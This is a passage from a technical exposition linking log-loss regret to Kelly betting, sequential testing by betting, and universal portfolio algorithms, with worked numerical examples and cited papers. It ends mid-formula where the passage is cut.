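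The entropy bound fails more severely for renewal processes. Their minimax regret is of order √n, but Jia and colleagues prove that their square-root entropy is at least of order n, so the bound is no better than the one for always forecasting 50%. On a record with no rain, for example, a renewal expert may forecast either 0 or 1/2 on each day, independently of its other forecasts. This gives 2ⁿ clearly different patterns, and a cover must represent them all, however poorly they predict the record. Most of these experts forecast 1/2 so often that they give the dry record a tiny probability. They hardly affect the regret, because the Shtarkov sum uses only the best expert's probability for each record.

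### Side information that no adversary controls

The forecaster cannot guarantee low regret in the threshold game because the adversary chooses each humidity reading in response to the outcomes. If she knows the n readings in advance, the thresholds produce at most n + 1 different patterns of forecasts. She can then keep her regret to at most ln(n + 1), which is 9.2 nats over 10,000 days instead of 6,931.

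Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors*, extend this to logistic regression. If the forecaster knows the set of xₜ in advance, but not their order, her regret is of order k ln n with no limit on the weights. Her prior depends on the known set, and she combines logistic mixtures with rules that divide the days by a flat boundary. Replacing k ln(Bn) with k ln n makes the class learnable when B is unlimited, though computing the forecasts can take time exponential in k. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (2026) sharpens the rate for side information known in advance to k ln(en/k) and shows that this order is the best possible in the worst case.

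The forecaster doesn't always need to know the side information in advance. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (Wu and Szpankowski, 2026) assumes that the side information consists of independent draws from one unknown distribution, and that the forecaster sees them one at a time. An adversary may still choose the outcomes after seeing all the draws. Each expert divides the possible values of the side information into two groups and forecasts a constant probability in each. The complexity of the dividing rules is measured by their VC dimension v, the largest number of values that they can split into two groups in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds. The regret is of order (v + 1) ln n, whereas the best earlier bound for general classes had a factor of ln² n.

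Wu and Szpankowski improve on earlier constructions by changing how weight is divided between the two groups that the next reading might belong to. Earlier constructions divided it equally whenever both groups were possible. Suppose that each rule puts at most one reading in the second group. After 100 readings, equal division leaves the rule that never uses the second group with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which adds 69 nats of loss. Wu and Szpankowski give more weight to the choice that leaves more rules close to the current one. In this example, the first group gets a fraction (t + 1)/(t + 3) of the weight at reading t, and the added loss over 100 readings is only 7.5 nats.

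The method depends on rules that sort readings into two groups. Wu and Szpankowski study a family of S-shaped curves that is just as simple by the analogous measure of dimension. They prove that, for this family, the logarithm of the length of any list accurate to within 1/n must be at least of order ln² n.

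## Log loss as the growth of a bettor's wealth

A forecaster's total log loss determines how much money she would make by betting on her forecasts. If two people bet at the same odds, the one with the lower log loss ends up richer, and each nat of difference multiplies the ratio of their wealth by e (about 2.72).

### Turning forecasts into bets

Suppose a bookmaker takes bets every evening on rain and on a dry day. At odds o(y), a one-dollar bet on outcome y returns o(y) dollars if y occurs, including the original dollar, and nothing otherwise. The forecaster bets all her wealth each time and divides it according to her forecast. If she forecasts rain with probability 0.7, she puts 70 cents of each dollar on rain and 30 cents on a dry day.

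At even odds, a winning bet pays back twice the stake, so she ends up with $1.40 if it rains and $0.60 if it stays dry. She would get the same result by keeping 60 cents and betting 40 cents on rain, because her 30 cents on dry weather cancels 30 of the 70 cents she bet on rain. Betting everything therefore isn't necessarily reckless, and a forecaster who says 50% gets her whole dollar back either way.

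In general, round t multiplies her wealth by pₜ(yₜ) × oₜ(yₜ). If she starts with one dollar, taking logarithms of the product gives

ln(wealth after n rounds) = Σ ln oₜ(yₜ) − total log loss.

The sum of log odds depends on the bookmaker and the weather, and is the same for everyone who bets at those odds. It cancels when we compare two bettors, so

regret = ln( best expert's wealth / forecaster's wealth ).

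In the three-day example, the forecaster gave the outcomes a joint probability of 0.336 and the expert gave them 0.648. If each starts with $1 and bets at even odds, the forecaster ends with 8 × 0.336 = $2.69 and the expert with 8 × 0.648 = $5.18. The logarithm of the ratio of the expert's wealth to the forecaster's is 0.66, the regret found earlier.

Every regret bound thus guarantees the forecaster a fraction of the wealth of the bettor she is compared with. A forecaster who mixes N experts equally ends with at least 1/N of the best expert's wealth, because she bets 1/N of her initial money as that expert does and keeps the proceeds even if the other experts lose everything. With the KT estimator, she ends with at least 1/(2√n) of the wealth of the best constant bettor after n rounds, which is one twentieth when n = 100.

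### Kelly's rule

Now suppose that the outcomes have true probabilities p(y), and that a bettor puts a fraction b(y) of her wealth on each. Her expected growth in log wealth per round is

Σ p(y) ln( b(y) o(y) ) = Σ p(y) ln o(y) − H(p) − KL(p, b).

Only the last term depends on how she bets, and it is smallest when b equals p. She should therefore divide her money in proportion to the true probabilities. Kelly remarked with some surprise that this division does not depend on the posted odds.

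The odds still affect how much she makes. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the reciprocals r(y) = 1/o(y) add up to one, and we can read them as the bookmaker's own forecast. The growth rate is then

KL(p, r) − KL(p, b).

A bettor's wealth grows in the long run if her forecast is closer to the truth, in KL divergence, than the bookmaker's. If she knows the true probabilities, any error in the odds helps her, whichever outcome it favours.

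For example, if the odds are even and the true chance of rain is 0.6, she bets 60% of her wealth on rain and 40% on a dry day, which is equivalent to keeping 80% and staking 20% on rain. Georgia Tech's *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026) summarizes the even-odds rule of staking a fraction 2p − 1 of wealth as "Bet your edge". Her wealth grows at an average rate of KL(0.6, 0.5) = 0.0201 nats a round. If it rains on 60 of 100 days, she ends with about 7.5 times her initial wealth.

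She could instead stake everything on rain each day, which would maximise her expected wealth. After 100 days her expected wealth would be 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, dollars for each dollar she started with. But she would be broke unless it rained every day, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²³. Kelly made the same point about his gambler with the noisy channel, who would be certain to go broke eventually if he staked everything on every tip.

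The rule changes when the bookmaker takes a cut. Equal bets on all sides then lose money, so the bettor should hold back some cash, and her stakes depend on the odds. Suppose three horses have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and pay 3, 3 and 2.5 dollars per dollar staked. Kelly's solution is to keep 60% of her wealth in cash, stake 30% on the first horse and stake 10% on the second. A dollar on the second horse returns only 90 cents on average, but it pays out when the first horse loses. Including this bet raises her highest possible growth rate from 0.059 to 0.069 nats a race.

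### What overconfidence costs

A bettor who misjudges the chance of rain loses KL(p, b) nats of growth a round. With a true chance of 0.6 and even odds, different forecasts have these results:

| She announces | Share of wealth staked on rain | Growth per round | Final wealth per dollar after 60 rainy days in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.0150 | 4.50 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.0201 | 7.49 |
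| 0.65 | 30% | 0.0147 | 4.37 |
| 0.7 | 40% | −0.0024 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 60% | −0.0845 | 0.0002 |

The bettor who says 0.7 is right that rain is the better bet, and her expected wealth grows by 8% each round. But in a typical run she ends up poorer than she started, because recovering from a 40% loss takes more than one 40% gain. Her log loss is higher than that of someone who always says 50%, which by the wealth identity means that she loses money.

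Many gamblers protect themselves by staking only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, a practice called fractional Kelly. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that a bettor who stakes a fraction λ of the recommended amount bets as a full Kelly bettor would with probability λp + (1 − λ)r, where p is her own probability and r is the probability implied by the odds. At even odds, a bettor who believes 0.7 and stakes half the Kelly amount acts as if she believed 0.6. If the true probability is 0.6, halving her stake exactly corrects her overconfidence. For a bettor who correctly believed 0.6, halving the stake would reduce her growth rate by only about a quarter.

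### A market of Kelly bettors

The bookmaker's odds have to come from somewhere, and they can come from the bettors themselves. Suppose that N people put all their money into one pool every evening, and those who bet on the actual outcome share the pool in proportion to their stakes. Bettor i owns a share wᵢ of the money and believes that it will rain with probability pᵢ. By Kelly's rule she puts wᵢpᵢ on rain, whatever the odds turn out to be. The total on rain is therefore Σ wᵢpᵢ, each dollar on rain returns 1/Σ wᵢpᵢ, and the probability of rain implied by the odds is

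price = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

If it rains, bettor i's share of the total wealth becomes wᵢpᵢ/price. The Bayesian mixture updates its weights in the same way. For example, two bettors who start with equal money and always assign rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 set prices equal to the forecasts of the earlier mixture of experts A and B. Beygelzimer and colleagues derive this result for a prediction market in which people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens.

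The regret bound also carries over, and it has a simple proof in terms of money. Suppose the price has a total log loss of L and bettor i has one of Lᵢ. Bettor i's final share of the money is wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all of it, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If the best forecaster in the market starts with 1% of the money, the price's total log loss exceeds hers by at most 4.6 nats, however long the market runs and whatever the outcomes. To beat the price by more than that, she would have to win more money than the other bettors started with.

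Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 trials, the distribution of wealth across beliefs was close to Beta(11, 6). Its mean, 11/17, is also the forecast from Laplace's rule. Money had moved from bettors with inaccurate beliefs to those with accurate ones. In another simulation, every bettor staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount. The market price was more volatile and resembled an average that gave recent outcomes more weight.

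These results assume that every bettor uses Kelly's rule, ignores her own effect on the price and learns nothing from the price. The last assumption is awkward, because a rational trader among other rational traders should assume the price reflects more information than she has, which leaves her no reason to trade. Like any mixture, the price is overconfident if all the bettors are overconfident in the same direction.

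### Samuelson's objection

Kelly maximised expected log wealth because log wealth adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He said this reason had nothing to do with how much a gambler values money. With probability one, a gambler who divides his money by Kelly's rule will eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed division, and stay ahead. Kelly knew that this argument depends on reinvestment. A gambler who is allowed to bet one dollar a week and can't reinvest his winnings should put the dollar wherever the expected return is highest.

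The economist Paul Samuelson objected that a strategy can be almost certain to finish ahead and still be the wrong one. In a 1971 article, reprinted as Samuelson (2011), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, he considered people whose utility from wealth x is proportional to x^γ/γ. Kelly's rule is optimal only for logarithmic utility, the limiting case as γ tends to zero. For any nonzero γ, it is suboptimal over any number of rounds and never becomes a good approximation to the optimal strategy.

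The even-odds bet with a 0.6 chance of rain shows how both men can be right. A bettor whose utility is the square root of her wealth does best to divide her money in proportion to the squares of the probabilities, which puts 69.2% on rain. If it rains on 60 of 100 days, she ends with 1.11 times her initial wealth, while a Kelly bettor ends with 7.5 times hers. The Kelly bettor finishes ahead with a probability of 82% after 100 rounds and 99.9% after 1,000. Yet the square-root bettor considers her own strategy over 100 rounds as good as a certain 50-fold gain, and Kelly's as good as a certain 20-fold gain. Her preference strengthens with more rounds, because her successes become larger as they become less likely.

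Bettors with other attitudes to risk follow other rules, and *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* covers the whole range. A bettor who maximises expected wealth puts everything on one horse, and an infinitely cautious one divides her money so that she gets the same return whichever horse wins. With γ = −1, a bettor in the rain example stakes about 10% of her wealth, close to half the Kelly amount.

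In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain what drives these choices (this is Larry Samuelson, not Paul). In a long game, a single frequency of good and bad rounds dominates the expected utility of a bettor with utility x^γ/γ. She bets as Kelly would if that frequency were typical. For the square-root bettor, that frequency is rain on 69.2% of days. The chance of rain on at least 69% of 1,000 days is about two in a billion, but her wealth would then be so large that this possibility determines her strategy. More risk-averse bettors respond in the same way to improbable runs of bad luck. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether it is wise to base a strategy on such unlikely events.

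Defenders of Kelly's rule mostly accept the mathematics. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct, and illustrates one of them with 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets. Every bet had an expected profit of 14%, and every run started with $1,000:

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
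| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

In the worst run, a Kelly bettor lost 98% of her money on a long series of favourable bets. Ziemba replies that the rule remains valuable for people who want long-run growth and understand this risk. He quotes Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that a portfolio does better "in the long run" if it eventually gets ahead and stays there, but added that this doesn't oblige an investor with a finite life and bills to pay to choose it. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, reprinted as Samuelson (2011), Samuelson also conceded that the log maximiser will beat him with odds that approach certainty, but denied that this was what he wanted.

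Long-run dominance therefore shows that a bettor who follows Kelly's rule will probably end up richer than one who follows another strategy, but not that everyone should prefer the rule. Samuelson's objection is decisive for someone choosing a pension unless her utility is logarithmic.

It has much less force when wealth is used only to measure prediction. If two forecasters bet play money at the same odds, the one with the lower log loss finishes with more wealth, and comparing the logarithms of their wealth gives the same ranking. Nobody's welfare is at stake, a point the statistician Glenn Shafer makes about scientific tests in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). A bettor who wants to discredit a theory can risk an amount too small to care about, so her bet is "not a chapter in decision theory". She uses the logarithm because the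 results of successive bets multiply.

### Wealth as evidence against a forecaster

Suppose that a forecaster claims her probabilities are correct. A sceptic can ask her to accept bets at the odds they imply, so that a dollar on an outcome to which she gives probability q(y) returns 1/q(y) dollars. If the sceptic bets according to his own forecasts p, his wealth after n rounds is

p(y₁, …, yₙ) / q(y₁, …, yₙ).

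Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the sceptic made the actual outcomes than the forecaster did.

If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the sceptic is playing a fair game. Outcome y occurs with probability q(y) and multiplies his wealth by p(y)/q(y), so the average factor is Σ p(y) = 1. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, implies that under these probabilities, if he starts with one dollar, the chance that his wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For example, his chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1/20.

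To prove this, suppose the sceptic stops as soon as he has at least $20. Stopping doesn't make a fair game favourable, so his expected wealth after any number of rounds is still $1. Since his wealth is never negative, this expectation is at least 20 times the probability that he has stopped. That probability is therefore at most 1/20 after any number of rounds, so the probability that he ever stops is also at most 1/20.

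The sceptic can therefore look at the data whenever he likes and stop when he is ahead. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. Someone who tests a fair coin at the 5% level after every toss, and stops at the first significant result, is certain to reject the hypothesis of fairness eventually.

The forecaster also doesn't have to say in advance which quantities she will forecast. Shafer imagines one who announces a distribution for rainfall on one day and for temperature on another, as she chooses. A sceptic who turns $1 into $1,000 over a year or two by betting against her has convincing evidence that she forecasts badly. If he stops after a promising start, a colleague can continue betting with his winnings. But he must count all the money he risked. A scientist who stakes $1 on each of 20 chemicals, loses the first 19 bets and gets back $20 on the last has only broken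 even.

Ville also proved a converse. As *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) states it, an event has probability zero under a forecaster's distribution if and only if some strategy of betting against her makes the bettor infinitely rich whenever the event happens. By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated forever, so some strategy of betting against her would make a sceptic infinitely rich if she were.

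### Testing a coin with the KT estimator

The sceptic needs forecasts of his own. Suppose the forecaster says a coin is fair, but the sceptic suspects a bias of unknown size and direction. He can bet with the KT estimator. Before each toss, he stakes a fraction |heads − tails|/(tosses so far + 1) of his wealth on whichever side has come up more often, so his first bet is zero.

If 70 of 100 tosses are heads, the best constant bettor, who says 0.7 throughout, multiplies her money by

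2¹⁰⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰ ≈ 3,745.

The KT bettor is guaranteed at least 1/(2√100) of this, or about 187 times his stake. He actually ends with 298 times his stake, regardless of the order of the heads. By Ville's inequality, if the coin is fair, the probability that his wealth ever reaches 187 times his stake is at most 1 in 187.

A conventional test makes the evidence look much stronger. The chance that a fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided in 100 tosses is about 1 in 12,700. Shafer explains the difference this way: a sceptic who had known the result in advance could have turned one dollar into 12,700, but he didn't know it and had to spread his money over other possible results.

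When the number of observations is fixed, however, betting can detect a bias less often than a conventional test. Suppose that the coin gives heads with probability 0.6. A conventional test that rejects fairness after 59 or more heads in 100 tosses has a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and detects the bias 62% of the time. Even a Kelly bettor who knows the true probability has at least 20 times her stake after the 100th toss only if she sees at least 63 heads, which has a probability of 31%. A milder form of Samuelson's objection therefore applies. Maximising expected log wealth suits experimenters who may go on collecting evidence, but it is not the best strategy for one who cares only about passing a threshold on a set date.

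### From a regret bound to a detection guarantee

The coin test also works for claims about other things. Suppose a claim is false and some expert in a class could gain g nats of log wealth per round by betting against it. A forecaster with regret at most R against that class then has log wealth of at least ng − R after n rounds. If R grows more slowly than n, her wealth eventually passes any threshold. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm.

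For a coin that comes up heads on 60% of tosses, g is 0.0201. A bettor who knows this frequency needs about 150 tosses to reach $20, while the regret bound guarantees that the KT bettor gets there by about 330. For a million dollars, the corresponding numbers are about 690 and 890. Not knowing the bias adds proportionally fewer tosses as the wealth required as proof rises, because regret grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses.

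Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025) turn this observation into a general theorem in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*. They work with e-values, which are non-negative payoffs whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim being tested is true. The payoff of a fair one-dollar bet is an example. Because the expected value can be less than 1, a single bet can test a claim that covers many distributions, such as "the average humidity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4". If X is the day's reading, X/0.4 and (1 − X)/0.6 are both e-values for this claim, and a bettor can divide her wealth between them every day.

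Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that if her regret against the best fixed division grows more slowly than n, her wealth has the highest possible long-run growth rate, even though she doesn't know the true distribution. Under a mild condition on the size of the fluctuations, the expected time until she rejects the claim at level α is about

ln(1/α) / g*

for small α, where g* is the expected growth per round under the best fixed division. No other way of dividing her wealth between the same e-values has a shorter expected time to this accuracy.

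The theorem applies, for example, to a mixture of all fixed divisions with the KT prior, which has a regret of at most (1/2) ln(n + 1) + ln 2. The experimenter can divide the wealth of the best fixed division in hindsight by 2√(n + 1) instead of calculating the mixture's daily bets. The result never exceeds the mixture's wealth, so the limit on false alarms still holds. The calculation of 187 for the coin used the same shortcut.

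In simulations, such strategies approached the best growth rate both when the claim was nearly true and when it was far from true. Online Newton step, a popular alternative that limits the size of the bets, did well in the first case, but its wealth grew too slowly in the second because the best bet was outside those limits.

A low-regret bettor can fail to detect that a claim is false if no expert in the bettor's comparison class could have profited by betting against it. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. The sequence is far from random, but half the tosses are heads, so no constant bettor makes money. The KT bettor has about 8 cents left of an initial dollar after 100 tosses and never recovers. An expert who always bet on the opposite of the previous toss would have become rich. Failing to make money against a forecaster is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster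 is right, and its strength depends on which strategies the bettor tried.

### Tests by betting in 2026

Neuroscientists often compare models of nerve cells by their log loss on new data, but the units are hard to interpret. Williams (2026), in *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, converts differences in log loss into recording time. One model uses the direction of a mouse's head to predict how often a cell in its brain fires, and a baseline assumes a constant rate. If the model's log loss is lower by g nats per time step, a bettor who uses it against the baseline needs about (ln 20)/g steps to reach 20 times her stake. She needed about 120 milliseconds of recording for a cell strongly tuned to direction and 11 seconds for a moderately tuned one, but never reached 20 times her stake for a weakly tuned cell.

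The model of the weakly tuned cell was also overconfident. If it were correct, the bettor's wealth would have grown slowly, at a rate equal to the KL divergence between model and baseline, but it shrank slightly. Williams attributes this to overfitting. He also warns that the analysis shuffled the time steps and ignored the dependence between neighbouring ones, so the times are best used to compare models.

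Machine learning developers can use the same method to watch for changes in the data that a deployed model receives. The change may come after months of normal operation, during which a bettor who always makes the same bet loses money that must be won back after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the initial dollar among many bettors, each of whom holds cash until a different starting date, so the one who starts just after the change has no earlier losses to win back.

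If the change comes after t observations, this reduces log wealth by about ln t nats plus a smaller term, or somewhat over 8 nats for t = 4,000. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm has a detection delay of at least order ln t. In their experiments, the method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier betting methods when the changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. The guarantee depends on a reference sample of normal data, and the method penalizes each bet to allow for errors in that sample.

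Experimenters can also use betting in a trial that never closes. In *Always-On Experimentation*, Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026) consider such a trial, in which researchers add new treatments when they are ready and drop those that look unpromising. Each treatment has its own bettor, who bets against the claim that the treatment's effect is no larger than some threshold. The researchers may use the results so far, but not future data, to decide what to add or drop. Because the trial tests many treatments, a further procedure limits the expected share of announced discoveries that are false.

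*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses a bettor's wealth as evidence that a program has lost the object it was following in a video. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) constructs a betting strategy for robust tests, and the strategy's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The expected detection time approaches the shortest any test could achieve as the permitted rate of false alarms falls towards zero.

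## Universal portfolios

A bet on the weather has one winner, and the bettor loses whatever she staked on the other outcomes. An investor's assets all change in value at once. Suppose she puts a fraction bᵢ of her wealth in asset i, and each dollar in that asset becomes xᵢ dollars by the end of the period. The period then multiplies her wealth by

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d.

Her loss is the negative logarithm of this factor, so it is below zero when she makes money. Her total loss is the negative logarithm of her final wealth per starting dollar, and regret is still the logarithm of the ratio of the best expert's wealth to hers.

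### The constant rebalanced portfolio

The experts are the constant rebalanced portfolios. Each one returns every asset to its own fixed fraction of wealth each period, by selling some of the assets that have risen most and buying those that have lagged.

Suppose the only assets are cash and a stock that alternately doubles and halves. Neither gains anything over two periods. An investor who rebalances every period to keep half her wealth in each multiplies it by 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 when the stock doubles and by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 when it halves. Since 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, she gains 12.5% every two periods, and after 100 periods each dollar has grown to about $361.

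The best constant rebalanced portfolio in hindsight never does worse than the best single asset, because keeping everything in one asset is such a portfolio. If the growth factors are independent draws from one distribution, no strategy has a higher long-run growth rate than the best of these portfolios. But constant rebalanced portfolios can't exploit patterns over time. Someone who knew that the stock alternates would hold it only when it was about to double, and would double her money every two periods.

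### Cover's algorithm

Cover (1991), in *Universal Portfolios*, showed how to compete with this benchmark without knowing anything about the market. Imagine that the investor divides her first dollar equally among managers, one for every possible constant rebalanced portfolio, and lets each manager reinvest what he has. If S(b) is the wealth that portfolio b would have earned so far per dollar, her combined holdings are

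∫ b S(b) db / ∫ S(b) db,

where the integrals run over all portfolios b. This is the Bayesian mixture with an even prior, with past wealth in place of the probability given to past outcomes.

In the example with cash and the volatile stock, she starts with half her wealth in the stock. After it doubles, managers who held more of it are richer, so her share in the stock rises to 5/9. After it halves, her share returns to 1/2. She then has $1.083, compared with $1.125 for the best constant rebalanced portfolio. After 100 periods she has about $135, while someone who held either asset throughout still has one dollar.

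As with any Bayesian mixture, the investor's final wealth is a plain average, here of S(b) over all portfolios b, so it does not depend on the order of the periods. Cover notes that a crash like that of 1929 hurts her no more than the same bad days scattered among good ones.

### A proof by volume

The average is close to the maximum if enough portfolios do nearly as well as the best one. Georgia Tech's lecture notes prove this by shrinking the set of all portfolios towards the best portfolio b*, the same device that gave the bound for logistic regression. Consider the portfolios of the form

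b = (1 − ε)b* + εv,

where v is any portfolio. They make up a fraction ε^(d−1) of the whole set, because a portfolio of d assets has d − 1 free fractions and each range shrinks by a factor of ε. In every period such a portfolio earns at least 1 − ε times what b* earns, since the part invested in v can't be worth less than nothing. The average wealth is therefore at least

ε^(d−1) (1 − ε)ⁿ × (wealth of b*).

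With ε = 1/(n + 1), the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is at least 1/e, so

regret ≤ (d − 1) ln(n + 1) + 1.

For two assets and 100 periods the bound is 5.6 nats, but in the example her regret is only ln(361/135), or about 1 nat. Cover explains the difference for two assets in long games, when the best portfolio holds a substantial amount of both. Her share of the best portfolio's wealth is then about

√(2π/(nJ)),

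where J is the average of (x₁ − x₂)² divided by the square of the best portfolio's growth factor. In the example J is 4/9, which gives a share of 0.376 after 100 periods. Betting on rain at even odds, with equally many wet and dry days, has J = 4 and a share of 0.125. If two stocks' returns differ by 1% a day, J is about 0.0001, and it takes many years for any constant rebalanced portfolio to get far ahead of the others.

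### Why portfolios are no harder than forecasts

Betting on which of d outcomes will occur is a special case of investing in d assets, in which one asset pays the posted odds each period and the others become worthless. No investor can therefore guarantee a lower regret over d assets than the minimax regret for constant forecasts over d outcomes.

The converse is more surprising, because ordinary markets seem far more complicated than horse races. Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, supply the argument. Take any forecaster for sequences of asset names, such as "stock, cash, cash". The investor splits her first dollar into one pile for each possible sequence, with sizes equal to the forecaster's joint probabilities. She invests each pile entirely in the asset its sequence names for that period. For two periods, the minimax forecaster gives these piles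 when the stock first doubles and then halves:

| Sequence | Best portfolio's pile | Investor's pile | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash, cash | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| cash, stock | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| stock, cash | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2 |
| stock, stock | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Final wealth | 1.125 | 1.05 | |

Multiplying out the half-and-half portfolio's growth factors shows that it also has a pile for each of the four sequences, though the piles differ in size from the investor's. If the forecaster's worst-case regret is R, each pile of any constant rebalanced portfolio is at most e^R times the investor's matching pile, so the portfolio's total wealth is at most e^R times hers. The investor doesn't need to manage dⁿ piles separately, because her portfolio on any day depends only on how much money is in each asset.

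The minimax regret for d assets is therefore the same as for constant forecasts over d outcomes, with leading term ((d − 1)/2) ln n. If the investor gives Cover's managers unequal sums, following the KT prior extended to d outcomes, Cover and Ordentlich show that

regret ≤ ((d − 1)/2) ln(n + 1) + ln 2.

For two assets this is (1/2) ln(n + 1) + ln 2.

The investor can also use signals and advice. If she sees one of k signals before each trade, such as which stock has done best lately, she can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each signal, which makes the bound k times as large. She can also treat professional investors' strategies as extra assets, like mutual funds, and compete with the best way of rebalancing among them, which may earn more than any single professional.

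### The cost of averaging over every portfolio

A computer can average over a grid of portfolios for two assets, but for ten assets, a grid in steps of 1% has about 4.3 trillion portfolios. Kalai and Vempala replaced the grid with random sampling in 2002. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard, 2022) states that their method still takes on the order of d⁴n¹⁴ operations per round, far more than some later papers reported.

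Faster methods keep a single portfolio and adjust it after each period. Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues (1998), in *On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates*, introduced exponentiated gradient for this purpose. It multiplies each asset's fraction by e raised to the power

η × (asset's growth factor / portfolio's growth factor),

then rescales the fractions to sum to one. The learning rate η controls the size of the adjustment. The trouble comes when an asset with a tiny share suddenly does much better than everything else. Suppose an investor has 0.1% of her wealth in asset A and the rest in B, and only A keeps its value. The ratio for A is 1,000, so with η = 0.05 its fraction grows by a factor of e⁵⁰ before rescaling. Almost nothing is left in B, and if only B keeps its value the next day, she loses another 43 nats.

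*Soft-Bayes* proves that this instability has no good remedy within the method. Whatever the learning rate, some sequence with just two assets makes the regret of exponentiated gradient grow almost in proportion to n. Its own update replaces the exponential by a straight line:

new fraction = old fraction × (1 − η + η × ratio).

In the same example, A's fraction rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, and the portfolio loses only 0.05 nats on the second day. No fraction can rise by more than η in a day. The regret on any market is at most 2√(nd ln d) + ln d, which is 962 nats for ten assets over 10,000 days.

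Online Newton Step uses the curvature of the loss to reduce the growth of regret to ln n. It approximates each day's loss by a quadratic function and keeps a d × d matrix that records how sharply past losses curved in each direction. But its regret bound is multiplied by G, the largest ratio of any asset's growth factor to the portfolio's. In the example above, G is at least 1,000. The investor can limit G by always keeping some money in every asset, but Luo, Wei and Zheng (2018), in *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret*, calculate that even the best amount to keep gives a regret of order d√(n ln n).

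Luo and colleagues removed the dependence on G with a method called Ada-BARRONS. An asset's fraction becomes tiny only after the asset has done badly, and by then the investor is usually well ahead of anyone who held a lot of it. If the asset recovers and she reacts quickly, her earlier lead can cover what she loses by holding so little of it. Ada-BARRONS adds a penalty that keeps every fraction above zero and uses higher learning rates for assets with small fractions.

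*Pushing the Efficiency-Regret Pareto Frontier for Online Learning of Portfolios* (Zimmert, Agarwal and Kale, 2022) introduces BISONS, which instead favours assets according to the smallest fraction each has had. The algorithm restarts whenever a neglected asset recovers strongly enough. Zimmert and colleagues prove that the regret over each completed stretch between restarts is at most zero against portfolios with at least 1/n in each asset, so only the last stretch adds to the bound. The computation per round doesn't grow with n because the algorithm stores only a summary of the past.

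The last column of the table shows the order of regret for ten assets and 10,000 days. It omits constant factors, and the costs also omit logarithmic ones:

| Method | Order of regret | Operations per round | Regret, d = 10, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover's algorithm | d ln n | d⁴n¹⁴ | 92 |
| Exponentiated gradient | G√(n ln d) | d | 152 × G |
| Online Newton Step | Gd ln n | d³ | 92 × G |
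| Soft-Bayes | √(nd ln d) | d | 480 |
| Ada-BARRONS | d² ln⁴ n | d^2.5 n | 720,000 |
| BISONS | d² ln² n | polynomial in d | 8,500 |
| VB-FTRL | d ln n | d²n | 92 |

An investor who always divides her wealth equally has a regret of at most n ln d, or 23,000 nats here. The guarantee for Ada-BARRONS improves on that bound only after about two million days, even ignoring its constant. The regret bound for Soft-Bayes grows faster with n but is smaller at this length.

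### The 2020 conjecture and VB-FTRL

For several years, the most promising way to achieve optimal regret with a reasonable amount of computation was to choose each day's portfolio by minimizing the total loss so far plus a log barrier, the penalty −λ Σ ln bᵢ. With λ = 1, adding this penalty is equivalent to adding d imaginary days to the record, one for each asset, on which only that asset pays. The penalty becomes infinite as any fraction bᵢ approaches zero, so the investor always keeps some money in every asset.

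van Erven, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problem*, asked whether this rule has regret of order d ln n without any assumption about the market, and said they believed it should. They had encouraging evidence. When only one asset pays each period, the rule coincides with Cover's algorithm. It also works when G is small, and when the market has only a few possible kinds of day.

Zimmert and colleagues proved them wrong two years later. For long enough games, the rule's worst-case regret is at least of order

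2^d ln n ln ln n.

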